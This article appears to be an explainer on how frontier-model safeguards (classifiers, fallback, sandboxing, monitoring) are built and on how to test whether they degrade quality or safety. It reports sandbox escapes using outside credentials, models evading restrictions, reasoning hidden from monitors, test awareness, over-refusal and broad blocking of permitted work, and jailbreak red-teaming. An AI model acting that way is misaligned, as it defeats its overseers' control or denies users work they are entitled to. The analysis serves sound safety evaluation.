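# Adding security and safeguards to frontier AI models without degrading quality or safety

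## What is added to a model before release, and what it can make worse

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are large language models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text until they can answer questions, write software and work for hours at a task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Almost no users of commercial models have direct access to the weights. Instead, they send text to the developer's servers through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests), and those servers use a good deal of other software besides the model to produce the response.

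Much of what developers add to a model before release consists of safeguards, which are measures to stop a deployed model from causing or assisting harm. Developers add them because many of a model's skills are dual use. For example, a model that can find flaws in a web browser can help an engineer patch them or a thief exploit them. But safeguards also turn away people with honest purposes and slow down answers, and some may interfere with the model's own good conduct or with outsiders' attempts to check it. We don't yet know whether developers can avoid these losses, and the answer probably differs between layers of safeguards.

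For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, run on the same weights, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), a document that reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Fable 5 is available to the public and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

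Anthropic had released its previous model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to only a handful of organisations because it thought existing safeguards were insufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public version, Fable 5, followed less than three months later. Anthropic's launch post attributed the change to better safeguards, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depends on them.

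### The path of a request

A user's account determines which version of the model their requests reach. Ordinary customers get Fable 5. Under vetted access, users or organisations can use a version with fewer safeguards once the developer has checked who they are and what they intend to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual checks in its report on frontier mitigations: identity verification, obstacles to opening several accounts, and security requirements for users with fuller access, since an attacker could otherwise get in through them. By November 2026, organisations could apply for Mythos through two Anthropic programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

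Developers also add classifiers, smaller automated systems that read requests or outputs and flag those that appear harmful. They train these classifiers on examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building frontier AI models, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. The cybersecurity screen has two stages. A probe, a very simple detector, screens all traffic by reading the model's activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text). It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Running the probe first saves money. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes need little computing power and add almost no delay, whereas the cost of a language-model classifier rises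 with every input it reads.

The screening continues after the first message. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns. A long task can therefore run for some time before the safeguards act.

A request that gets through reaches the model, which is itself trained to refuse some requests. Developers do this by showing the model examples of declined requests and by rewarding answers that human or automated graders prefer. This is the only layer in a request's path that is stored in the weights, so it goes wherever they go, whereas a developer can switch a classifier on or off for each customer. The Frontier Model Forum warns, however, that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo trained refusals. These refusals handle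 many everyday harmful requests. When Anthropic sent single harmful requests to Mythos 5 with no outside safeguards running, 97.09% of the answers were harmless. Fable 5, with its classifiers on, scored 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. The scores are probably close because the test covers 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy and the new classifiers target only a few of them.

An output classifier then reads the answer. Some classifiers can do this while the model is still writing and cut the text off midway. This layer exists because a harmless-looking request can lead to a harmful answer, and a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past safeguards) often disguises what the user wants.

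When a classifier flags a request, the model's developer can refuse it or send it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. In Claude's apps, flagged Fable 5 requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and the app told the user. The API blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason and a category, but software developers could opt in to fallback. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

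Because of fallback, Fable 5 users are really using two models. In its risk assessment, Anthropic treats Fable's behaviour as generally a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. But its main behavioural audit, which ran about 2,900 simulated investigations, tested the model without its safeguards. A lighter follow-up of roughly 440 investigations tested the model as deployed, with all its safeguards. It concentrated on attempts at misuse, and over half of the conversations ended up with Opus.

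The last layer works after the user has received the answer. Anthropic requires all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers, to be retained for 30 days. It says it will use the records only for safety, to find attacks spread over many requests and harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly flagged. Human reviewers can settle ambiguous cases that automated systems get wrong, but they are slow, and customers may not want strangers reading their conversations.

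### The layers around the model

Other measures do not act on users' requests. One is weight security, which protects the model's weights from theft. A thief who copied them would have the model without any classifier, account check or log. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

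Sandboxing limits a model's network access, its file permissions and the tools it may use without human approval. Models have escaped weak sandboxes in tests. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%.

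Internal monitoring covers the model during training and during use by the developer's own staff. Before the June release, it detected Mythos 5 getting around restrictions to finish tasks and, in at least one case, parallel copies of the model working aggressively against one another over shared resources.

### Safety and security

Safety here concerns what a model does or helps others do. Security concerns protecting the model, its weights and its computing environment against theft, tampering or escape. For example, a classifier that blocks a request for malware is a safety measure, while encrypted storage for the weights is a security measure. Sandboxing is both, because it contains the model and limits the harm it can do.

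Developers use the words "security" and "safeguards" loosely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the safeguards required to deploy models "safely and securely" and places them under a board committee for safety and security. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises a "Safety & Security Framework" that covers both reducing large-scale risks and the cybersecurity of the models. Anthropic applies one label, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3, a tier in its own scheme), both to classifiers that block questions about chemical and biological weapons and to its controls against the theft of model weights. The Frontier Model Forum separates the subjects more clearly and leaves organisational security out of its report.

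Readers need to know whether a developer's claim covers security or safeguards, because the two affect different people. An overcautious classifier annoys customers. Tight control of the weights mostly burdens the developer's researchers and the outsiders who want to test the model. Security affects customers later, through delays. When OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company's largest training run of its kind was on hold with no date for resuming.

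### Three kinds of degradation

Degradation here means a loss measured against the same model without the added layer, not against a different model. In November 2026 Anthropic had to answer accusations that it had trained Claude to sabotage users' work, as described in the Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage users"). It had trained limits on certain AI-development skills into Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released that month. On open-ended research tasks, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions, and the limits were an obvious possible cause. Anthropic's spokesman Edwin Arbus replied that models without the recent training changes, including Opus 5.5, were overcautious in the same way. That is fairly weak evidence against blaming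 the limits, since Opus 5.5 is a different model. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with and without the limits would settle the question.

The most familiar loss is in quality, through refusals, weaker answers, delay and higher cost. A biologist who asked Fable 5 an ordinary research question in June 2026 would usually have received an answer from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic chose to divert most biology and chemistry requests to that model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of diverted questions "sometimes comically" broad. Counting only refusals can miss this loss. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of Anthropic's set of harmless but sensitive prompts, sent through the API, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. The test ran with fallback switched on, so a question that Fable 5 diverted and Opus answered presumably counted as answered.

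A layer can also damage a safety property, a trait that makes a model safer to use, such as honesty or staying within its instructions. Another safety property is monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of bad intent. If a developer penalises the model in training whenever the monitor flags a problem, the model may learn to stop misbehaving, or it may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while misbehaving as before. In the second case, the monitor would flag fewer problems, so the safeguard would seem to be working better when it had stopped working. The Frontier Model Forum advises against training methods that could reward such concealment.

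Outsiders can lose the ability to test the model. Anthropic paid volunteers to look for jailbreaks in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the private contest on Fable itself produced none in 2,000 submissions. Anthropic says contestants were held back because they had no API access and so could not automate their attacks at scale, they could not rewind a conversation after a block, and identity checks kept their numbers down. These restrictions make sense when the model is dangerous, but they also make the result less informative about attackers who don't face them.

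### Whether every layer must cost something

Many people who build or use these systems expect every added safeguard to have a downside. The argument is strongest for classifiers. Harmful and harmless requests overlap, particularly in dual-use fields, so a classifier strict enough to catch nearly all the harmful ones will also catch harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an inherent trade-off. Developers under pressure tend to choose the stricter side. Anthropic said it accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable 5 sooner, and conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* that, "out of an abundance of caution", it blocks some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Classifiers also take computing power to run, even if they make no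 mistakes.

The opposing view is that any one classifier has this trade-off, but a better classifier can stop more attacks while interfering with fewer honest users, because it separates the two kinds of request more accurately. Anthropic's later releases are the best evidence for this. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company promised that its September 2026 models would intervene 85% less on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less on cybersecurity. In November it reported a further drop of about 55% in all blocks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, with biology blocks down by about 40%, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. If the two biology figures measure the same thing, which is not certain, blocks in that field have fallen to about 9% of their June level (0.15 × 0.60).

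Another argument for the safeguards is that Anthropic would not have offered the public a model of this class without them. Even a biologist who keeps getting Opus 4.8 instead has therefore gained a stronger model for everything else.

The improvement looks real, but the figures are Anthropic's own, and they count all blocks, not just mistaken ones. A developer can reduce blocks by distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately or by letting more requests through, and only an equally careful measurement of robustness can show which happened. The figures also compare each release with the previous one, so Fable 5.2 could block far fewer requests than Fable 5 and still do worse on biology than the same weights would without a classifier.

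## Stating the claim of no degradation and designing the comparison

"The safeguards do not degrade the model" is too vague to test because it leaves out the baseline, the tasks, the users, and how much loss counts as degradation. A testable version might be that, with the same weights and settings, switching on the classifiers and fallback lowers the share of tasks completed by less than 1 percentage point, both for software engineers and for biology students. The 1 point is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that still counts as no meaningful degradation. The tester has to fix it before seeing any results. The idea comes from drug trials, where a company may want to show that a gentler drug works about as well as the standard one.

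Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI safety evaluations as scientists read each other's papers, by asking what the evaluators measured and which claims that supports. For example, Anthropic wrote in Fable 5's launch post that in sessions with no fallback, Fable's performance was "effectively the same" as Mythos 5's. That is probably true, but it would be true with almost any classifier, even a poor one, because the comparison excludes every session in which the classifier triggered a fallback.

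### The baseline

The two versions should differ only in the added layer and be tested with the same tools, instructions, time limit and grader. DRACO, for example, is a set of 100 research tasks on which one language model grades another's reports. The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) cites the benchmark's own finding that changing the grading model can move scores by 10 to 25 points. The ranking of the systems stayed the same, so a single grader can still support a comparison. Using a different grader for each version, however, could easily hide a loss of 1 point or make one appear where there was none.

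Instructions are easy to overlook as a safeguard. The June model had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic dealt with most of this by changing its app's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every conversation. API users don't get that prompt, so "safeguards on" means something different in the app than in the API.

Testers also need to check that both models being compared have the same weights. thezvi pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had tested an early version that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Anyone who compared that version with the released Fable 5.2 would wrongly attribute a difference in the weights to the classifiers.

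A safeguard trained into the weights can't be switched off for a comparison. The nearest equivalent is to compare two models that went through the same training except for the part being tested. Developers make versions of this kind. Anthropic, for example, says it gives outside evaluators a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. Such a pair would allow a fair comparison if nothing else in the training differed.

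Running the model with its safeguards off can be dangerous. Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic had temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access. This is a sensible precaution, but if only the guarded model can browse the web, any difference in results could come from the safeguards or from web access. Both versions should run in the same restricted environment, even though this makes the test less like ordinary use.

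The margin has no standard size, but one sensible rule is to keep it well below the gap between the model's score and its fallback's. On DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 difficult web-research prompts, Mythos 5 answered 87.0% fully correctly, compared with 84.8% for Opus 4.8. With a margin of 2.5 points, a developer could send every prompt to Opus 4.8 and still claim no meaningful degradation. The published error on each score is also more than 2 points either way, so DeepSearchQA is poorly suited to measuring how much fallback degrades performance.

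### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose a tester gives the same 500 tasks to both versions. The guarded version fails 30 tasks that the unguarded one passes, and passes 20 that the unguarded one fails, for a net loss of 10 tasks, or 2 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the difference is not statistically significant. It would still be careless to conclude that the safeguards had no effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 0.8 points to a loss of about 4.8. The test was too small to establish whether the safeguards degraded performance. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a difference, so treating "no significant difference" as success rewards developers for testing less.

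A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. It starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the developer passes only if the data rule that out. For tasks that each version either passes or fails, with both versions attempting the same tasks, the number of tasks needed is roughly

n ≈ 6.18 × d / δ²

where d is the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree and δ is the margin, both written as fractions. The disagreement rate comes in because tasks on which both versions pass, or both fail, add nothing to the difference between them. If there is no true loss, the measured difference has a variance of about d/n. The 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)². The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a version whose true loss equals the margin, and the 0.842 gives a version with no true loss an 80% chance of passing.

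With disagreement on 10% of tasks and a margin of 1 point, the comparison needs 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.01², or about 6,200 tasks. Halving the margin quadruples that number. With only 500 tasks, the margin is √(6.18 × 0.10 / 500), so the test can rule out only losses larger than about 3.5 points.

Many well-known benchmarks are far smaller. GDP.pdf, a test of reading dense professional documents, has 100 prompts. If the two systems being compared disagreed on 10% of them, the test could rule out only losses of about 8 points or more. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 on it by 7.3 points, so the test could not reliably rule out a loss as large as the one from routing every prompt to Opus 4.8.

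Some of the disagreement arises because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If the safeguard is a classifier that either lets a request through or diverts it, the tester can use a design that avoids this noise and needs fewer tasks. The tester collects the unguarded model's answers once, runs the classifier over them, and replaces only the flagged answers with whatever the user would have received. The two versions can then disagree only on flagged tasks. If the classifier flags 2% of tasks, d is at most 0.02 and about 1,240 tasks are enough for a 1-point margin. This design doesn't work for trained refusals or a changed system prompt, which can alter every answer.

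A test with no failures can mislead in a similar way. If a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This estimate, called the rule of three, approximates the failure rate p at which n trials would produce no failures only 5% of the time, or (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. No harmful answers in 300 attempts is therefore compatible with a true rate of 1%. To show that a classifier blocks fewer than 0.05% of harmless requests, a tester would need to send it about 6,000 of them without a single block.

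Anthropic's launch post reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests in an outside partner's cybersecurity test. The post didn't give the number of requests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the model's true compliance rate.

The rule also assumes that the trials are random draws from the traffic that matters, but attackers don't act at random. The 2,000 submissions that failed to jailbreak Fable 5 in Anthropic's private contest would give a bound of 0.15%, but the next attacker can learn from those failures, and someone who finds a method that works can use it every time.

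### Requests, sessions and groups of users

Developers can state error rates per request or per session, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000. An agent (a model that uses tools to work through a long task) might send 200 harmless requests in one session. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag per session is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. An engineer who runs one such session every night would have a session wrongly flagged about three times a month.

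The errors are probably not independent. Requests in the same session share a subject, and the classifier often rereads much of the same text each time. A session spent repairing a login system may set it off repeatedly, while a session spent on a wedding budget never does. One false flag per 2,000 requests averages 0.1 per 200-request session, however the flags are spread. If they come in clusters of 20, only 0.5% of sessions have any, but those sessions are probably ruined. If no session has more than one, 10% of sessions are affected. The 9.5% is therefore close to the worst case for the number of people affected, and the true figure could be much lower. Counting affected sessions directly is better than calculating them from a per-request rate.

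Averages over all users can also hide large losses for some of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer diverts 5% of sessions to a model that scores 10 points lower. The average falls by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, which is within a 1-point margin, but a researcher whose sessions are always diverted loses all 10 points. If the developer publishes only the average, that researcher can't tell that the claim of no degradation doesn't apply to them.

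Published fallback rates suggest that how often fallback happens depends on the kind of work. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. On GDPval-AA, which simulates office and professional work, Artificial Analysis measured 2%. When it tested Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback supplied about 4% of the output tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce. A task that falls back adds little to a share of tokens if its answer is short, so the 4% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8% of tasks and doesn't necessarily mean that fallback had halved since June.

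A claim of no degradation should name the groups most likely to encounter the safeguards, and the developer should test the margin in each. For Fable 5 these would include biologists, chemists, security engineers and people who build AI models. Each group needs its own set of tasks, perhaps 6,200 of them. Testing more groups also makes it more likely that a harmless safeguard will fail at least one test by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test, it will pass in all of ten independent groups only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The developer therefore needs either more tasks per group or a short list of groups, chosen before the test.

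### What the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scores can show

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share weights but have different safeguards, so comparing their scores could help show what the safeguards change. Anthropic reports in the system card that Fable scores about the same as Mythos where the classifiers don't trigger and about the same as Opus 4.8 where they do, as one would expect from the design. This is hard to check against the published scores because Anthropic decided test by test which of the two versions to run.

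Many of the headline capability results are for Mythos 5, which scored 78.5% on ArxivMath, a set of recent research-level mathematics problems, and 28.6% on CritPt, which covers research physics. Someone who chooses Fable 5 based on these scores is relying on results from a model without Fable's extra safeguards. The difference may be negligible in mathematics, but it would matter a great deal in biology. Some figures were also mislabeled, and two days after the release, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the card.

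Even where there are results for both versions, they may not be comparable. On the GDP.pdf benchmark, its maker, Surge AI, scored Fable 5 at 29.8%, while Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 72.7%. Surge counted only prompts on which the model met every condition in the marking scheme, while Anthropic counted the share of conditions met, so the gap isn't evidence that the safeguards degraded the model. Anthropic also said it couldn't reproduce Surge's numbers.

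The June test of single harmful requests is a better match, and the two versions' scores on it differed by less than the margin of error. This is encouraging, but the test measures how often the model gives harmless answers, not how well it does a biologist's work. The margin of error also reflects only the noise in the test, so it can't replace a non-inferiority margin, which someone has to set by deciding how much loss is acceptable.

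The same weights can get three different scores in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 shows what the model can do with the cyber safeguards lifted. Fable 5 with fallback performs about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus answers the flagged requests. For the graph in its launch post, Anthropic ran Fable in a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of diverting them, and it made no progress. The blocked score is the right one for judging whether Fable itself helps attackers, but a security engineer using Claude's app gets the performance measured with fallback.

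Outside evaluators had to make the same choice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that they could aim for a "pure" evaluation of Fable, without help from Opus, or a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. This choice can easily affect the score more than any real degradation from the safeguards does. If the classifiers flag 8% of tasks on a pass/fail test, counting every flagged task as a failure lowers the score by up to 8 points. But if evaluators leave those tasks out, the remaining ones no longer represent the full test.

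Artificial Analysis (2026) took the practical approach and labelled it clearly. It published Fable 5's launch score, 64.9, with a note that Opus 4.8 was the fallback model, and it lists the model publicly as "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)", where "Max" refers to the amount of reasoning. But the scores change for reasons unrelated to safeguards. A week later, on a revised version of the index, Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 at 60 and Opus 4.8 at 56. By September it listed Fable 5 at 62, and the newer Fable 5.1 could fall back to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The difference between a June score and a September score could therefore combine changes in the model, the index and the fallback.

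None of these outside scores measures how much the safeguards degrade the model, because the evaluators had only the guarded version. Mythos 5 wasn't publicly available, so they couldn't test it for comparison. Anthropic could make this comparison fairly easily by giving both versions the same tasks under the same settings and publishing the paired results.

### What single prompts and refusal rates miss

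The same design works for safety, but good safety measures are harder to find, and quality scores can't replace them. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Safety got worse in some combinations of model and harness where accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, went up, and in others where it went down. A harness isn't a safeguard, but this is good evidence that a layer added around a model can damage its safety while leaving its abilities intact. The safety figures came from small samples, with 50 requests per condition and three runs of the single-message tests, so they are better for detecting large changes than for ruling out small ones.

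Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) sets out the company's advice on designing safety tests. It starts from the point that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on tests someone built. According to Business Standard, the paper separates observational tests, which describe how a model behaves, from causal tests, which check whether a particular change altered that behaviour. A claim of no degradation is causal, and a good score for the guarded model alone can't support it because the unguarded model might have scored even better.

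Much of the advice concerns refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide will score perfectly on a test that rewards refusal, while leaving people in danger without help. In a passage that Ryan quotes, Anthropic counts turning such a person away as a failure in its own right. It recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. This matters especially for added safeguards, because almost any extra classifier will raise the refusal rate and is therefore almost certain to pass a test that counts refusals as safety.

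*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over many steps, supports this advice. Mistral Large 3 completed unsafe tasks 58% of the time and over-refused 33% of the time. A single refusal rate would have hidden that the model was both too permissive and too strict.

Testing one message at a time misses harm that builds up gradually. Anthropic gives the example of a user planning a romance scam who presents it, step by step, as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, and it fails the whole conversation if any answer is inappropriate. Preliminary results in *BLINDSPOT* suggest how long such a test may need to run. Of 16 unsafe runs, none became unsafe in the first four turns, half had done so by turn 11, and the last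 did at turn 19. Because the sample includes only unsafe runs, it doesn't show how often agents fail.

Some evidence suggests that single-message tests can give a reasonable first estimate of how often a model refuses. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates in single-message and multi-turn tests for eight models. The rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more in the multi-turn test and four refusing less. The prompts and tools also differed between the tests, so the number of turns may not explain the gap. But an error of 6.3 points is far too large for anyone trying to rule out a 1-point loss, and two tests can agree on how often a model refuses while disagreeing about whether it eventually gives in.

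Grading whole conversations makes the comparison harder to run. Once the guarded and unguarded models give different answers, the simulated user replies differently, and the two conversations diverge. A tester can still pair them by their starting scenario, but should expect more disagreement within pairs and so need more scenarios. A classifier that ends a conversation on turn three also gives the guarded model fewer chances to fail. That is a real gain if the user was planning a scam but a loss if the user was investigating fraud, so the test needs both kinds of user.

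Anthropic warns that AI graders can overlook harmful content, prefer longer answers, or favour models from their own developer. A grader may also mark an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even when dangerous details follow. Such a bias distorts a comparison between two versions of a model most when the safeguard changes the feature the grader is biased towards. For example, if a safeguard makes the model add more warnings, a grader that rewards warnings will report an improvement in safety that may not exist. Anthropic advises checking graders against human experts, and in this comparison the experts should check answers from both versions.

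Models can also notice that they are being tested. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned suspecting a test more often than any other recent Claude model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that reasoned a lot about the tests they were taking respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. Comparisons between versions may therefore be more trustworthy than absolute rates, provided that both versions suspect a test about equally often. A tester can check this by counting how often each version mentions being tested, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

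## Measuring what blocking classifiers cost

Blocking classifiers suit a with-and-without comparison better than most safeguards do. Anthropic's researchers have published two detailed papers on theirs, which they call constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor.

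### From written rules to a threshold

Developers build a constitutional classifier from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, block advice on purifying restricted chemicals but allow high-school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. A language model without the usual harmlessness training then writes requests and answers, some that the rules block and some that they allow. The developers translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples for variety, and add a pool of ordinary harmless text. Finally, they train a language model on the labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful. The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the answer. The second classifier estimated after every token whether the full answer would be harmful.

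The developer then chooses a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, sometimes many more. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested Qwen Guard, a classifier from Alibaba that labels text safe, unsafe or controversial. Blocking only the "unsafe" text caught 47% of the harmful samples and, going by the paper's published figures, wrongly blocked about 7% of the safe ones. Blocking the "controversial" text too caught 84% of the harmful samples but wrongly blocked about 46% of the safe ones.

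Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on a set of multi-turn conversations, with looser limits of 5% on two other sets. Under limits like these, better training lets a classifier catch more attacks. Adding training examples written from the rules on *allowed* content improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without blocking it.

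### What the first classifiers cost

Anthropic red-teamed a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. About 183 took an active part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. To win the full $15,000 bounty, a participant had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it unusable as a product.

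The paper's low refusal rate comes from a later system that covered only chemical weapons and was tested against automated attacks instead of paid attackers. It stopped over 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is a difference of 19 conversations, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points.

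No system in the paper both withstood paid attackers and had a refusal rate that low. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the full range of weapons the prototype covered, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the rate for chemical weapons alone. This version resisted a sample of the red-teamers' old prompts better than the prototype had, but the red-teamers never attacked it directly.

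Chemists had a larger share of their queries blocked than the average user did. On 1,000 chemistry-related queries from ordinary chatbot users, the classifiers blocked 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier benchmark. At a fixed level of robustness, larger classifiers generally produced fewer of these false positives, which suggests that the small ones lacked the chemistry knowledge needed to distinguish difficult questions from dangerous ones.

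The paper also estimates, using Anthropic's API prices, that the classifiers added 23.7% to inference cost, which is the cost of running the model to answer requests. In 1,000 sampled exchanges, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so inputs made up about 97% of what the classifiers read. The overhead would probably have been lower for a product with short questions and long answers, because it costs more for the model to produce each answer token than for a classifier to read it.

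### How the successor cut the computing cost

The first change in the 2026 system was to use a single "exchange classifier" that reads the request and then checks each stretch of the answer in that context as the model writes it. The old output classifier read answers without the questions, so it could miss an answer that looks harmless by itself but is harmful as a reply to a particular question. The exchange classifier used a larger model to read answers than the old system did, so it needed 50% more computing power.

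To bring this down, Cunningham and colleagues added a first-stage classifier that uses less compute, the same two-stage arrangement as in Fable 5's cybersecurity screen. The first stage doesn't block anything, so it can flag a lot of harmless traffic without users noticing. Their first version used a language model about a third the size of the second-stage model and passed on about 10% of traffic. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, although a factor of 3 came from updating the second-stage classifier alone. The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, since (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/10) ≈ 0.77.

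Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already produced. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. On recorded jailbreaks, the probe did almost as well as the second-stage classifier. But it flagged harmless science requests more often, which is worrying because scientists will encounter this safeguard. Adding the second-stage classifier's score helps but may not remove the problem, because the probe's score still has a weight of 0.55 in the final decision, against 0.45 for the classifier's.

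Anthropic tested the finished system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new classifier runs alongside a live product and records what it would block without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. If both percentages use the same units, the second stage flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges it received.

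A shadow deployment is a good way to estimate false positives because it uses the real mix of requests and inconveniences nobody, but it can't show how people respond to a block. Someone who is blocked may rephrase the question and be blocked again, or give up, so the live rate could differ from the shadow rate. The paper is also slightly unclear about the measurement period, since one caption dates its refusal rates to the first week after deployment.

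Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
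| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small language model first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

### Comparing the two generations

The final design's 3.5% overhead is a share of the cost of running the older classifiers, not of running Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the paper, puts the overhead relative to the model at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. This is fairly close to the 0.8% implied by the 2025 estimate (3.5% of 23.7%), although the classifiers and the guarded models weren't the same. The share would probably be higher for a cheaper model, because the second-stage classifier costs about the same to run whichever model it guards.

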